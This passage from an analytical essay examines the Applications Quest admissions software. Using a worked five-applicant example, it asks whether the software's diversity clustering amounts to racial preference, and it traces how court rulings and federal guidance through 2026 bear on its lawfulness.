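Gilbert defended the program against this kind of charge at the Washington seminar that year, where Clegg also spoke. He said that to give preference, "you must identify the thing you want to give preference to", and that the software cannot pick out race and add points for it. The EDU Ledger quoted him as saying that every difference, whether in race, gender or grades, "is treated in an equal way." He told The Daily Pennsylvanian that a university could "actually prove that race is not the deciding factor."

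The earlier five-applicant example can test this claim. The program put A, B and C in one cluster and recommended C, the only Black applicant, because C differed most from the other two. Suppose C were White, with the same grade, essay rating and major. The clusters would stay the same, but the average differences within the first one would change:

| Applicant | Average if C is Black | Average if C is White |
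|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| C | 1.03 | 0.03 |

B is now the most unusual of the three, so the program recommends B instead of C. Only C's race has changed, so race determined whether C was recommended, even though the program never awarded points for it.

Race can also decide an individual case if the program instead chooses the list with the highest Difference Index. C's race makes no difference here, because A gets the place either way. But if A were Latino, like E, instead of White, A and E would differ by a full point less, and C would take A's place.

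Gilbert is right that the calculation does not favor any particular group. If every Black applicant in the example were White and every White applicant Black, the numbers in the matrix would stay the same, and C, now the only White applicant, would still get the place. In the summer research program, where 85% of the pool was Black, being White made an applicant more unusual. The advantage goes to whoever is rare in the cluster, and at a mostly White university that will often be a minority applicant.

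Gilbert can say that no race has a permanent advantage, but applicant B can still object, "I would have had that place if applicant C had been White." Equal protection law protects individuals, so it applies mainly to B's complaint.

The Supreme Court had already rejected a plan that could favor students of any race. In 2007 it struck down school assignment plans in Seattle and Louisville. Seattle could use race as a tiebreaker when a high school had too many applicants. This favored White students at some schools and nonwhite students at others, depending on who would bring the school closer to the district's overall racial mix. Gilbert cited both cases in the abstract for his Princeton CITP talk as evidence that racial preferences were "either over or on their way out", and offered his program for school assignments and hiring as well as admissions.

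Before 2023, a university could reasonably have argued that Seattle's tiebreaker used race by itself, while Applications Quest combined it with other attributes, as *Grutter* allowed. This would have been a defense of using race in a limited way, but Gilbert claimed that the program gave no preference at all.

At the seminar, Shirley Wilcher, executive director of the American Association for Affirmative Action, called "preference" a loaded term and said that giving it any legitimacy helped people who wanted to abolish affirmative action. Gilbert, by contrast, had promised diversity without preference, so he accepted his opponents' standard and then had to show that the program met it.

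### Fine distinctions and individual experience

Penn dean Eric Kaplan doubted that software could make fine distinctions or tell which applicants would best match the university. Gilbert's best answer is that staff can make the fine distinctions themselves, within each cluster. A counselor may well find it easier to choose among ten similar physics applicants than between a physicist and a musician.

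But if the three applicants Penn most wants are in one cluster and the program allows two from each, the university must either give one up or depart from the plan. Kaplan's objection is therefore strong against treating the list as the decision, but much weaker against using the clusters to organize the reading of applications.

Lisa Zhu, who chaired Penn's United Minorities Council and wrote a column for The Daily Pennsylvanian, told the newspaper that the program "only talks about diversity on a macro level", although minority students' experiences differ. The scoring method supports her criticism. Two Black applicants have a difference of 0 on race even if one grew up in Lagos and the other in rural Alabama. Their essays might describe very different lives, but the program receives only a counselor's rating of each essay. If both essays are rated 8, they add nothing to the difference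 between the two applicants.

A university could add attributes such as birthplace or languages spoken, which would capture some of what Zhu had in mind, but they would not show what an experience meant to the applicant. Gilbert does not seem to have replied to her directly, though he could say that staff can still read the essays before they decide.

### Weights and the evidence they leave

Gilbert advises keeping the weights equal, but a university could still double the weight on race. This abuse would be easier to detect in the software than in a committee. A committee reader who gives race extra weight may not know how much, but an investigator could find a weight of 2 in the software's settings if the university has kept them. The investigator could also run the software on the same pool with and without race and count the names that change. In the five-applicant example, removing race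 changes the list from C and E to B and E, so one of the two places depended on race.

Some opponents of affirmative action wanted this kind of information. In 2004 the National Association of Scholars was using freedom-of-information laws to find out how much emphasis public universities put on race. Its executive director, Bradford Wilson, stopped short of endorsing the program but told Black Issues In Higher Education that it "could be quite popular" if universities thought it would make individual review easier.

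Marjorie Powell, a spokeswoman for Wilcher's association, thought the software could help prevent lawsuits, although the association had not yet examined or tested it. Its records might have discouraged some suits by showing rejected applicants that race had made no difference to their results. But those records would also have helped an applicant like B show that race had affected the decision.

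Two mathematicians praised the idea to Mason when Gilbert presented it in Berkeley. William Massey of Princeton, a founding organizer of the conference, called it "a very clever idea." Arlie Petters of Duke, who had worked on admissions and found the process "so subjective," liked having quantitative tools to guide people's judgments, which is a more modest role for software than choosing the class. Both spoke two years before Gilbert published his first figures, and neither addressed the law.

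No scholar unconnected with Gilbert seems to have published a detailed critique of the program. The closest independent research is on a different kind of tool, algorithms trained on past data to rank applicants. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), researchers repeatedly trained models on random resamplings of the same data and checked whether each applicant's rank was stable. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, whereas perfectly stable rankings would have kept 20% there. Removing race data made the outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants.

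Applications Quest does not learn from past decisions, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But a university could run a similar test by changing the number of clusters, or leaving out a few applicants at random, and counting how many people are recommended every time. If someone is recommended with 75 clusters but not with 70, a university that used 70 would find it hard to tell them the rejection was fair, whatever part race played.

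### How the law moved

Gilbert and Lewis wrote in 2008 that the program was "compliant with all legal decisions" on affirmative action, and Gilbert told Vice much the same in 2014. This was their own reading of the law, and no court appears to have ruled on the software.

Gilbert and Lewis illustrated their advice on scholarships with an imagined program for African American men that accepted applications from everyone. To keep the money, winners would have to attend monthly meetings and a conference for African American men, and write a paper on African American men and achievement. Gilbert and Lewis wanted these rules to keep out people who applied only for the money or to "prove a point." But a court might think the rules were meant to discourage applicants of other races, and neutral selection software would not remove that risk.

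By 2008 voters in California, Washington and Michigan had banned racial preferences in public education, narrowing where universities could use race. The EDU Ledger reported that Ward Connerly, the businessman behind the campaigns, had targeted five more states that year but had already given up in Missouri and Oklahoma. The Supreme Court upheld Michigan's ban in April 2014, in *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action*.

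Gilbert's distinction was most likely to hold up under these bans, because they prohibited preferential treatment but did not explicitly prohibit considering race. But Michigan's ban covers preferences for "any individual or group," so even if a university said that the program favored no group, B could still argue that it had favored C.

Abigail Fisher, a White applicant, sued the University of Texas after it rejected her, and in 2013 the Supreme Court required the university to prove that race-neutral alternatives would not work well enough. Gilbert told Vice that universities found it impossible to prove this and to show that they had given no preference, but that "that's exactly what the software is able to do." Using the software would not have proved the first point, because comparing applicants by race is not race-neutral. A university would still have had to explain why running the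 program without race was not enough.

Texas won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 2016, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Race-conscious admissions remained lawful, but according to *Holistic Review in Race-Conscious University Admissions*, race could only be "a factor of a factor of a factor", and the university had to meet a heavy burden of proof. In the five-applicant example, race contributes 7 of the 14.24 points of difference, or about half. Its share would fall with more attributes, but a university might still have struggled to describe Applications Quest as giving race so small a role.

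### The 2023 ruling

The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina on June 29, 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) summarized the ruling as barring universities from considering race as a factor, whether as a "tip" for minority applicants or to make the student body more diverse. Applications Quest is meant to make the student body more diverse, and it uses race to do so when race is among its attributes. The ruling rested on the Constitution and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also binds private universities that take federal money.

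The universities had argued that race helped some applicants and never counted against anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts found this argument "hard to take seriously" because admissions are "zero-sum". In the five-applicant example, C can likewise gain the place only if B loses it, even though the program gives no points for race.

Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) explains that the Court also objected to stereotyping. Universities cannot assume that students contribute something different simply because their races differ. The program's scoring relies on a similar assumption, since it adds a full point whenever two applicants' races differ, without any information about how race has affected either of them.

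The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* leaves open when a classification counts as race-based, because the universities never disputed that they were making race-based decisions. A lawyer could try to argue that clustering does not count, but this would be difficult because the program reads each applicant's race and can change its recommendation when that entry changes. Using the program with race as an input in ordinary university admissions would now almost certainly be unlawful.

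The policy analyst Mitch Ambrose (2023) reported that universities can still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if they tie it to each applicant's individual experience. This makes Zhu's objection more important. The program can compare racial categories, which the Court prohibited, but only an essay rating represents the individual experiences that the Court allowed universities to consider. A counselor could rate an essay highly for the determination an applicant showed against discrimination, but could not raise the rating because of the applicant's race.

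Gilbert does not appear to have commented publicly on Applications Quest since the ruling.

### Running it without race

A university chooses which attributes the software compares, so it can leave race out. It would still need to check whether it may lawfully use the others. Gilbert and Lewis suggest comparing national origin and gender. Title VI covers national origin as well as race, and using gender raises questions under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. Title IX covers admission to most public universities and to graduate programs, but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges.

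A university that wants students from different regions, income levels and fields of study should have little trouble defending its choice to run the software without race as a factor. That choice is harder to defend if the university picked those attributes because it hoped they would increase racial diversity. Lawyers call an attribute a proxy when a university uses it as a substitute for race.

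Federal officials have taken opposing positions on this. In August 2023 the Biden administration told universities that they did not need to ignore race altogether. According to Education Week (2023), its guidance noted that students from disadvantaged backgrounds are disproportionately students of color and more likely to attend schools without the courses colleges look for. A university could have read this as encouragement to compare applicants by family income or what their high schools offered.

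The Trump administration's Education Department took a much stricter view in a February 2025 letter. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the letter suggested that race-neutral policies, such as dropping standardized tests, were unlawful if universities adopted them to increase racial diversity. Taft's *Agency Update* reports that the department also told institutions to stop relying on outside contractors or "aggregators" to get around the ban. Under this reading, a university that bought Applications Quest to preserve its racial mix could have been breaking the law even if the software ignored race.

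The American Federation of Teachers, a union, challenged the letter, and Judge Stephanie Gallagher struck it down in August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government dropped its appeal in January 2026. Gallagher had faulted the department for trying to change schools' legal obligations without following the proper procedures, so her ruling did not give universities a general right to use proxies.

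Two cases about selective high schools offer more support. The courts in both accepted race-neutral criteria as a way to promote racial diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, as Jenner & Block notes. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented from those refusals, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested he probably agreed with them. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Court could still decide the question differently.

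Federal pressure continued after a court struck down the letter. In July 2025 the Justice Department had issued its own guidance, which treats any practice that distinguishes people by protected characteristics as a potential violation, according to Skadden's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum on Unlawful Discrimination for Recipients of Federal Funds* (2025). Debevoise & Plimpton's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes the guidance as non-binding, but the law firm Fisher Phillips warned universities that it remained in place after the Education Department abandoned its appeal over the letter. In early 2026 Higher Ed Dive reported that the Education Department would keep using Title VI itself against diversity programs.

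Running the program without race is therefore probably lawful, and the university can best defend it by giving a reason unrelated to race for each attribute. If staff kept changing the attributes until they liked the racial makeup of the list, a court could treat the saved settings as evidence of their intent.

That may make the software unattractive to the universities most interested in racial diversity. The legal scholar Vinay Harpalani argues in *Secret Admissions* that flexible holistic review will become more important as universities look for other criteria that help them enroll racially diverse classes. He also argues that such a process is inherently obscure. Applications Quest would require universities to specify those criteria in advance. This would give applicants a clearer idea of how they had been judged, but it would give the same information to the lawyers of anyone who sued.
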